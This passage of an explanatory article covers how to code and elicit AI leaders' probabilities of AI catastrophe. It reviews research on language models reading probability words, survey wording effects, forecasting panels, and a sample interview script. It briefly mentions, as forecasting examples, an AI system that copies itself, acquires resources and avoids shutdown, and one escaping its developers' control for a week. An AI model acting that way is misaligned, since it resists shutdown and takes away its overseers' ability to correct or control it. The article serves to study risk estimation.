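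Ranges need a different measure, and the overlap Wintle and colleagues used for intelligence phrases works well. If one coder enters 15% to 60% and the other 25% to 80%, their ranges share 35 percentage points out of a total span of 65, an overlap of 54%. The coders should then compare their reasons. If one missed a clause in the answer, they can correct the entry. If they still disagree after rereading it, the published range should cover both readings, 15% to 80%, because averaging would hide the ambiguity in the remark.

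### When to record no number

Some remarks should be quoted rather than converted into a probability range. "Non-zero" and "not inconceivable" exclude almost nothing, so any percentage would come from the person compiling the estimates. Hinton was judging other people's estimates when he called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", as was Holden Karnofsky when he doubted figures below 10% or above 90%. Christiano's September warning was conditional on building superintelligence without better safety methods, and he gave no probability for either that condition or the outcome. Jokes, such as Grady Booch's comparison with oxygen gathering in a corner, should also be left unconverted.

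Other remarks fail only at the last step, because the range is too wide to be useful. A compiler should choose the cutoff before starting, so as not to keep a wide range just because the speaker is interesting. One possible rule is to publish no number if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if two coders cannot agree on what the event is. Under this rule, the range of 0.2% to 90% converted from the phrase "a high risk" alone would fail, while the range of 5% to 65% based on Christiano's own figure would pass.

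Armstrong and Sotala would probably want to keep something from most statements that don't yield a usable probability. They recommend extracting whatever part of a vague prediction can be checked, without making it weaker or stronger. That part might be the event, the condition or the reason for concern. It can go in the table in the speaker's own words, with "no number" in the probability column.

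Leaving out people who refuse to give figures could bias the list, since they may be more or less worried than those who offer them. AI Impacts found a related problem with timelines, where people who volunteered predictions in public tended to expect AI about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. If 12 of the 30 people on a list have no number, its compiler should say that the median covers only the other 18 and print the 12 quotations beside it.

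## Language models as readers of probability words

A compiler with hundreds of interviews to code can use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Finding the relevant phrases is the easy part. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had a small, cheap model pick out expressions of uncertainty such as "I think". When they marked 300 samples by hand to compare, about 97% of the model's picks were correct and it had missed no expressions. However, the sentences came from models' own answers, which are tidier than a podcast transcript.

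It is harder to tell how well models turn the phrases into numbers, because researchers have tested them on three different tasks involving words like "likely". A model can estimate what probability a speaker meant by the word, use the word to express confidence in its own answer to a question, or forecast the event itself. Only the first task turns a speaker's phrase into a number. A model could do it well and still be overconfident about its own answers, or bad at predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

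### Reading a speaker's phrase

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, first showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." They asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was, in steps of 5 from 0 to 100. The sentences combined 14 uncertainty phrases with 60 statements that nobody could check, so participants had little besides the phrase on which to base their answers.

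The researchers then gave ten models the same task and compared each model's average for a phrase with the human average. Google's Gemini was off by 4.1 points on average and OpenAI's GPT-4 by 4.6, while a single person was typically off by 8.9. The two worst models were off by more than 20 points, not much better than the 25 that random answers would produce.

A good model is therefore a better guide to how the average reader interprets a phrase than a randomly chosen person is. But it is a poor guide to how much readers disagree, because most models' answers clustered on a few numbers. Asking a model about "could happen" a hundred times will probably not reproduce the 15% to 60% range that covers most people's answers, so a compiler still has to get that range from human surveys.

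An earlier comparison was less favorable. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4's answers differed from those of 123 people on 12 of 17 phrases, by 15 points for "likely". Prompting GPT-4 in Chinese instead of English moved its median for "we doubt" by 40 points, although most phrases changed much less. A compiler should therefore code a remark in the language the leader used.

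*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model eleven words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", with no speaker or topic. Each model answered ten times with only a number and ten times with a number and a short explanation. The researchers then compared the answers with averages from 20 older human studies.

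The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and the models' add up to about 96%, so the models averaged about 5 points higher than people per word. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", they averaged only about 1 point higher.

The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The human average combines people who take "possible" to mean a chance near zero with others who take it to mean a chance near 50%. The models' average is close to the second meaning. An AI leader who calls extinction "possible" may well mean a chance near zero, and the model's number could then be almost 50 points too high.

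Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it didn't remove the upward shift, and the models disagreed more with one another. It also led to strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another model gave "almost certain" 1% because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing. Explanations are still worth requesting, because a compiler who reads them can catch errors that a number alone wouldn't reveal.

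Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model converted consistently between numbers and phrases. They gave the model a number, asked for a phrase that described that number, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. If a model turns 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error is 5 points. They ran this check 150 times per model. The table shows six of the results.

| Model | Average two-way error (points) |
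|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemma4 26B | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama3 8B | 27.7 |

The last two models did worse than a model that always answered 50, which would have an average error of 25 points. Even a good model cannot reach zero error, because it uses a limited set of phrases. GPT-5.5 gave only 15 different final numbers, so its average error could not be lower than about 1.7 points.

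A low two-way error doesn't show that a model understands what other people mean by probability words. A model that converted "likely" to 40% and 40% back to "likely" would have no error on that word, but it would misread almost everyone who uses it. The study also used only one wording for each prompt, so different wording might change the numbers.

Leaders usually speak in longer, messier sentences. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had online workers rate how confident whole sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, then scored models against the average ratings. GPT-5's typical error was about 13.5 points (the square root of its mean squared error, 183). A much smaller model that the researchers trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7 points.

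Both errors would probably be larger for interviews with AI leaders. Language models wrote the test sentences as answers to factual questions. The researchers also discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, keeping 12,762 of 50,000, so the test left out much of the disagreement that makes real remarks hard to code.

### When the model has its own view of the event

Belem and colleagues ran a second experiment with statements that models and people could probably identify as true or false, such as claims about which city is the capital of Peru. As before, only the speaker's belief mattered. A person who says it is "likely" that Lima is the capital expresses the same confidence as someone who says this about the wrong city.

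The six models that had matched people best gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People's overall gap was much smaller. When the researchers added 400 science questions, nine of the ten models again showed the effect, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

The bias can also affect summaries. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called a claim "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. When it was the false claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, ChatGPT wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Neither headline reports "probable" faithfully, though the second may be better for public health.

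The claim that AI will cause human extinction is a forecast, so no one can yet know whether it is true, but language models give it a fairly low probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) collected estimates from 241 models of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10%, and 90% of the estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

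If the effect that Belem and colleagues found carries over to forecasts, a model will read too low a number into a worried leader's words. It could also make leaders seem to agree more than they do. Suppose people would read one leader's phrase as 20% and another's as 60%, and a model gives a quarter of the weight to its own estimate of 10%. It would code the phrases as 17.5% and 47.5%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 30. (The weight is invented, and the real effect seems to vary a lot between phrases.)

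The vaguer the remark, the greater the risk that a model's reading of it reflects the model's own estimate. If a model returns 10% for Demis Hassabis's "definitely non-zero", the compiler can't tell whether the number came from his words or is the model's usual answer to questions about extinction. Kauk found that more expensive models tended to give higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive, so changing models could change the coded probabilities even if both models interpreted the phrases equally well.

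The prompt should make clear whose belief the model is estimating. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports that models asked what someone believed sometimes judged whether the claim was true instead. They did better with beliefs attributed to a third person than with sentences beginning "I believe". A compiler should therefore ask "What probability does the speaker give this event?" instead of pasting in the leader's words as though the user had said them.

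### Hedges in a model's own answers

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan and colleagues list "very likely" at 85% for people and 36% for GPT-4o. The 36% is based on how often GPT-4o's own answers were correct. The title suggests that models badly misread the phrase, but the 36% doesn't measure what probability GPT-4o would think a chief executive meant by it.

The researchers had models answer questions using expressions of uncertainty, then searched for the number for each expression that best predicted whether the answers were right. If every answer contains only one expression, that number is the share of correct answers among those using it. If a model uses "very likely" in 100 answers and 36 are right, the phrase gets 36%. Because some phrases are rare, the researchers also adjusted the numbers so that similarly worded phrases would have similar values.

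Even with this adjustment, "likely" came out at 0% for GPT-4o, compared with 66% for people. The 0% figure is unusable as a translation. The comparison used a single set of science questions, and too few answers may have included "likely" to give a sensible value.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether the human numbers could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The numbers did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school math, where a correct answer had only a 41% chance of receiving a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Numbers fitted to GPT-4o's own record raised this to only about 60%.

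A separate table for each model would not fully solve the problem, because models use the same phrase differently from task to task. Liu and Cohan measured the confidence of 13 models by asking for several answers to each question and checking how often the answers conflicted. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a phrase on one set of questions predicted the confidence behind that phrase with an error of about 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on different sets of questions.

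These results matter if a compiler asks a model how sure it is of its codes. Ulmer and colleagues found that the confidence five commercial models expressed differed from their accuracy by up to 44 percentage points, so a model's note that an entry is "very likely" correct is a weak reason to skip checking it.

### Checking a model's codes

Hiding the speaker's name may matter even more for a model than for a human coder. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four models 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Adding a Green Party label made a "positive" code 46 points more likely, compared with 22 points for human coders in an equivalent analysis. The models' figure was 14 points in a more cautious analysis. Center-left and center-right party labels also affected the models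 but had no clear effect on human coders.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem when four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements. One model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". A name such as Geoffrey Hinton's could shift a model's codes in the same way, although rating agreement is a different task from interpreting a phrase.

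Deleting the name may not be enough, since a model may recognize a famous quotation. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that identifying a quotation's author is still hard even for leading models, but it also gives an example in which GPT-5.1 named Alice Walker when asked directly and left her out when the question was indirect. The compiler can ask the model in a separate session who said each remark, and count a remark as not blind if the model identifies the speaker. Asking the model whether the speaker influenced its code is less useful. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), models inferred authors' identities from their dialect but rarely mentioned this when explaining their decisions.

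Next, the compiler can test the same phrase on a different topic. Suppose a model reads "a real chance" as 45% in a sentence about a company opening an office and as 20% in one about human extinction. Some drop is reasonable, because people also assign lower numbers to the same words when the event is rare. If human coders go from 45% to 38%, that explains 7 points of the model's 25-point drop, and the other 18 are probably the model's own bias. This bias differs between phrases, so using the human codes for remarks like these is safer than adding 18 points to every entry.

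The comparison with human coders should use real remarks about AI, coded blind, because good results on other material may not carry over. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), a comparison of human and model codes for political news, warns that coders who agree on one set of material can err in opposite directions on another. Fifty remarks would reveal a large bias but would be too few to measure a small one precisely.

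Running the same model again does not replace human coders, because a model can consistently repeat the same mistake. In the Austrian study, Meta's Llama models gave nearly identical codes on every run, but their agreement with human coders was at best 0.56 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

Finally, the compiler should publish the model's name and version and the exact prompt along with the quotation and the number, so that others can repeat the coding.

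## How to ask leaders for probabilities that can be compared

Compilers often have to guess what a leader meant because nobody asked. An interviewer can remove much of the guesswork by asking which event, date and condition the leader has in mind. The wording of a question also affects the answer, sometimes enormously, so two leaders' numbers are comparable only if both answered the same question.

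### How wording changed researchers' answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause and time period they specified.

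| Cause and period | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so answers to the question about control should have been lower than those to the general one. They were higher on average. The 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

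The medians make this effect look larger than it was. People favor round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. On the question about control, 51.4% of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with at least 41.2% on each of the other two questions.

The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. The researchers may expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have given the date little attention.

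The format of the question also mattered. In another part of the survey, participants assumed that AI able to outperform people at every task will exist, then divided 100% among its possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%. This was well below the 16.2% from the general extinction question, even though assuming that such AI will exist should raise the figure. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered it.

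According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 48% of respondents to the 2022 edition gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, another 25% gave it 0%, and the median was 5%. This result became famous as the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. That claim changes "extremely bad" to extinction, omits the assumption that highly capable AI will exist, and treats the respondents as the whole profession. Someone could use the same answers to claim, just as misleadingly, that a quarter of AI researchers see no risk.

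The "half" could also come from the 2022 question about losing control, which had a median of exactly 10%. Only 162 people answered it because the survey assigns its questions at random and most participants never saw this one, as the survey's leader, Katja Grace, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some critics wrongly assumed that everyone else had skipped it. In 2023, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it. Because the question was assigned at random, the 162 people are a small sample but not a biased one.

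In 2023, 38% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, down from 48%. Researchers may have become less worried, but the organizers had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, so the two groups were different.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey still left out conferences on AI and ethics. Only 15% of those invited took part, so people who fear AI may also have been more willing to reply. However, AI Impacts found the same 5% median among participants who had given the subject little or no thought. That is good evidence about who replied, but it doesn't address Mitchell's complaint about who was invited.

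### Percentages and odds

A much larger effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute questioned the public. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director. Karger's team asked several hundred people for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. The team then showed the same people eight or ten known small probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller.

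The examples and the format changed at the same time, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested a way to separate them. One group would see familiar odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin flip, and another would see tiny percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning.

It is also unclear which answer is closer to what people believe. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the lowest-probability examples, and several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything the researchers could name. If so, they considered 1 in 30 million no more carefully than 2%.

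Grace doubts that the AI researchers' real estimate is tiny rather than the 5% they reported. Someone who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would pick 0% or 1%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI also give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't, even though they have had more time to notice how small some risks are. Both arguments are sensible but indirect, and when Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters.

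Leaders can be careless with small probabilities too. Karger recalled a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI causes human extinction. By Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." That is nearly the chance of rolling a six with one die. If the journalist had made this comparison, Khan could have confirmed or lowered her number.

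### Surveys that fix the event and the date

The institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on particular risks. For each of several dates, they gave one probability that humanity would be extinct by then and another that a catastrophe would have killed at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For all causes combined, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

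Asking about catastrophe and extinction separately showed where the groups disagreed. The experts' probability of catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction was six times as high. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone, which a single question about "doom" would have hidden.

Participants first answered privately, then debated in teams. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger thought the debates had changed few minds overall, and that news during the tournament might explain part of the experts' drop.

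The people who answer a well-defined question may still be unrepresentative. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risks as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a reader who had studied the tournament report, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves. Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, held from May 19 to June 10, 2026. For each of two scenarios, participants estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario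 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The institute put a similar question to AI models in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Philip Tetlock is part of. It started with GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The project publishes the median and repeats the exercise weekly. The AIRO figures in the table are from September 10, 2026.

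| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, no scenario given | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These rows are comparable because the event is nearly the same in all of them. The models' figure for 2050 is three times the experts', and slightly different wording is unlikely to explain a gap that size. The models did answer about three months later, with more recent news to draw on. (Their forecasts also move from week to week, which may be why Harford reported a figure of under 5% for 2050.)

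The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the effect of rapid progress as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. AIRO includes a similar but narrower comparison. In AIRO's launch post, the institute reports that the models' estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when progress over the next six months was assumed to be faster than each model had forecast.

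Separate scenarios let readers apply their own beliefs about AI progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and slow progress 20% likely would combine the experts' figures for 2050 into 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 1% = 4.2%. This estimate is rough because it ignores everything between the two scenarios and treats group medians as one person's estimates.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. An expert could therefore truthfully call a major AI disaster likely while giving LEAP's larger catastrophe only a 2% chance.

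Exact definitions matter most when something close to the event happens. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided this did not count, because the models had already been released. If the question had been about governments "cracking down on AI", forecasters could have argued over whether the suspension counted.

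Even the Forecasting Research Institute has reported a forecast as if it answered a different question. In an earlier wave of LEAP, it asked experts what share of the panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the original wording after critics objected.

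A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders shows how widely answers can vary when a question gives a date but defines the event loosely. Before an invitation-only summit on existential risk, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean 34% and the range 5% to 95%.

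The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A third did not count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. So the 25% cannot be compared with LEAP's 5% for 2100, which is a different group's estimate of a different event.

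### Working back from 2100 to 2030

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, but an interviewer can ask which earlier events would change it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, first asking each for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000 at any time, with AI as a proximate cause. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change the estimate. An event could also depend on an earlier one, so the answers branch into a tree.

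The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. For example, "AI takes away people's rights" might become a question about whether AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

Some questions are more useful to a forecaster than others because their answers would change the forecast more on average. Suppose a leader gives extinction a 10% chance, and a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign would raise the estimate to 30%, its absence must lower the estimate to 5%, because today's estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their probabilities (0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 5 = 10). The estimate would then change by an average of 8 points (0.20 × 20 + 0.80 × 5). A sign that would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1% chance of appearing would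 change it by less than 1 point on average, so it is less useful to watch for.

McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure. They scored each question by how much a forecaster would learn from its answer, as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn by finding out for certain whether AI causes extinction. Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and the 10 most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%, while the best one from the websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average.

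Only eight raters took part, and they were mostly skeptical about AI risk. The method is also slow, and the team suggests drafting only one or two questions per interview in future, which would suit a busy executive.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used the same idea to try to settle an argument between 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks, and the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

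The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 points by only about 1 point on average. The skeptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance, but Karger said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The question is worth asking a skeptical leader because it gets a commitment to raise their estimate tenfold if a specific thing happens.

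The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. The longer period explains only part of the skeptics' increase from 0.12%, because this question also counted less extreme outcomes, such as a large fall in population. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. An interviewer who asks about only one date could mistake a disagreement about timing for a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all.

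### A short interview script

The following questions take perhaps ten minutes. The event is LEAP's, so the answers can be compared with the panel's.

1. **Define the event.** "I'm asking about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years."
2. **Give a date.** "Please think about two deadlines, the end of 2030 and the end of 2050."
3. **Ask for a range before a point.** "For each deadline, what are the lowest and highest probabilities you would find reasonable? Which single number is closest to your view?"
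4. **Ask with and without intervention.** "What is your number for 2050 if governments and companies keep their current policies? What is it if the major powers agree by the end of 2027 to halt work on superintelligence? How likely is that agreement?"
5. **Ask for the independent impression.** "Have you adjusted your number because other people disagree with you? What would it be from your own reasoning alone?"
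6. **Ask what would change the answer.** "What could happen by 2030, with at least a 10% chance, that would change your number most? What would the number become if it happened, and if it didn't?"
7. **Read it back.** "Here is the sentence I plan to publish. Is it what you believe?"

The interviewer should use plain words. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. A term such as "misalignment" could therefore mean different things to two leaders who both seem comfortable with it.

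Suppose an executive gives a range of 1% to 15% for 2050, with a best estimate of 5%. The executive's estimate is 6% under current policies and 2% with a halt, and the executive gives a halt a 25% chance. These answers are consistent, because 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 2% = 5%. Without adjusting for other people's views, the executive would say 12%. The executive's biggest warning sign would be an AI system escaping its developers' control for a week. The executive gives that a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and says it would raise the estimate to 13%.

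If the executive adds that the estimate would otherwise stay at 5%, the figures are inconsistent, because 0.20 × 13 + 0.80 × 5 = 6.6. Either today's figure should be higher or the estimate should fall to 3% after four quiet years. The interviewer can point this out and let the executive decide which figure to change.

The published sentence might then read, "After allowing for other people's views, the executive estimates a 5% chance, with a range of 1% to 15%, that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the end of 2050." A second sentence could give the 6% and the 2%. Anyone compiling leaders' estimates could then use these figures without converting them.

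Some of the steps have much better support than others.

| Step | Support | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event | Tested | Changing the stated cause changed researchers' answers, and forecasters gave very different numbers for catastrophe and extinction |
| Give a date | Partly tested | LEAP's figures rise steeply with later dates, but a 100-year deadline hardly affected the researcher survey |
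| Range before point | Inferred | Someone who has already said "10%" may just build a range around it |
| With and without intervention | Partly tested | Experts gave different numbers for different scenarios, but nobody knows whether those numbers are accurate |
| Independent impression | Inferred | Geoffrey Hinton's two figures were more than 50% and 10% to 20% |
| What would change the answer | Tested | Interviews produced more informative questions than popular forecasting websites had |
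| Read it back | Inferred | Most of the known reporting errors would be obvious to the speaker |

"Tested" here means the step made a difference in a study of researchers or forecasters. Nobody appears to have tried the whole script on the heads of AI companies, who have more at stake in how their answers sound.

The same person has to answer both halves of the intervention question, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows. The organizers of an event at Harvard took the general extinction question from the 2023 researcher survey and added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. Their audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with the researchers' 5%. The added word may have raised the number, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, picked from bands instead of typing a figure, and answered more than two years later.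 Asking one group about both situations avoids these differences. MIT's *Delphi findings* does this for 24 kinds of AI risk, comparing experts' ratings under business as usual with their ratings after practical countermeasures.

An interviewer with time for only one follow-up should ask for the most important missing detail. The "over 10%" that Axios reported from Evan Hubinger already has an event and a time horizon, so the best follow-up would have been "How far over?" When Sundar Pichai called the risk "pretty high", the best follow-up would have been to ask for two numbers, the risk before humanity responds and the risk after.

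### Leaders who refuse or object

Leaders sometimes refuse because they dislike the wording of the question. Amodei disliked the term "p(doom)" but still gave a percentage. The script never uses the term, so it would have avoided his objection and might have led him to say what he meant by "really, really badly".

Asking for a range first should help with Demis Hassabis's objection to false precision. For someone like Lila Ibrahim, who thinks any figure would be a guess, comparisons may be easier than numbers. The interviewer can ask whether the catastrophe is more or less likely than rolling a six, then try 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and stop when the leader can no longer say. Someone who answers "less likely than a six, more likely than 1 in 1,000" has given a range of 0.1% to 17%. The public's answers to Karger's team suggest that the examples can raise or lower the number people give, so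 every leader should hear the same ones in the same order. A leader who still can't answer has given no estimate and should be listed that way.

Other leaders will refuse to give a number because it could end up in a headline or a lawsuit, and better wording won't help with that. An anonymous survey might help, as it did with the 59 AI safety leaders, but it would report the views of a group, so readers wouldn't learn what any particular chief executive thinks.

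Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind the website If Anyone Builds It, consider a single probability of disaster defeatist. They would prefer several, each assuming a different response from society. If most people give high probabilities because they think the world won't act, but everyone takes them to mean that it can't, people may stop trying to prevent the disaster, and the forecasts would help cause it.

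Asking the intervention question addresses much of this. Suppose two leaders both put the overall risk at 50% and the chance of an international halt at 20%.

| | Without a halt | With a halt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leader | 51% | 46% | 0.80 × 51 + 0.20 × 46 = 50% |
| Second leader | 60% | 10% | 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 10 = 50% |

The two leaders look identical on a p(doom) list, but the first thinks a halt would barely help, and the second thinks it would remove most of the danger. A senator deciding whether to support a halt needs the middle columns far more than the last.

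The risk if a halt happens is not quite the same as the risk a halt would remove. Governments might agree to stop only after a terrifying accident, in which case a halt would happen only if AI had turned out to be especially dangerous. A leader who reasons this way could give a high figure for the risk if a halt happens and still think the halt itself was very helpful. To find out what a leader thinks a halt would achieve, the interviewer can also ask, "What if they signed the same agreement tomorrow, with no accident beforehand?" LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid progress has the same limitation, and the institute says only that it partly identifies the added risk from rapid progress.

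Conditional questions don't address Yudkowsky and Soares's other complaint, that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards and forget what the numbers mean. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the field. That is a claim about how people should react to a probability, which better wording can't settle.

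The leader of an AI company, unlike an outside forecaster, also has some control over the conditions, such as whether the company releases a model. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators use AI forecasters with access to a lab's code, training runs and research notes to estimate the chance of specific disasters if the lab goes ahead, such as a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 or 12 months of deployment. An interviewer could ask the chief executive a similar question: "If you release your next model, what is the chance that it contributes to a biological attack within a year, and what is the chance of such an attack if you don't?"

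## Whether a leader's stated probability carries information

If an interviewer asks every question in the script and gets clear answers, the published number will match what the leader believes, but that belief may not be based on evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without evidence, and they think estimates of AI extinction should be treated the same way.

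### The objection that the numbers are baseless

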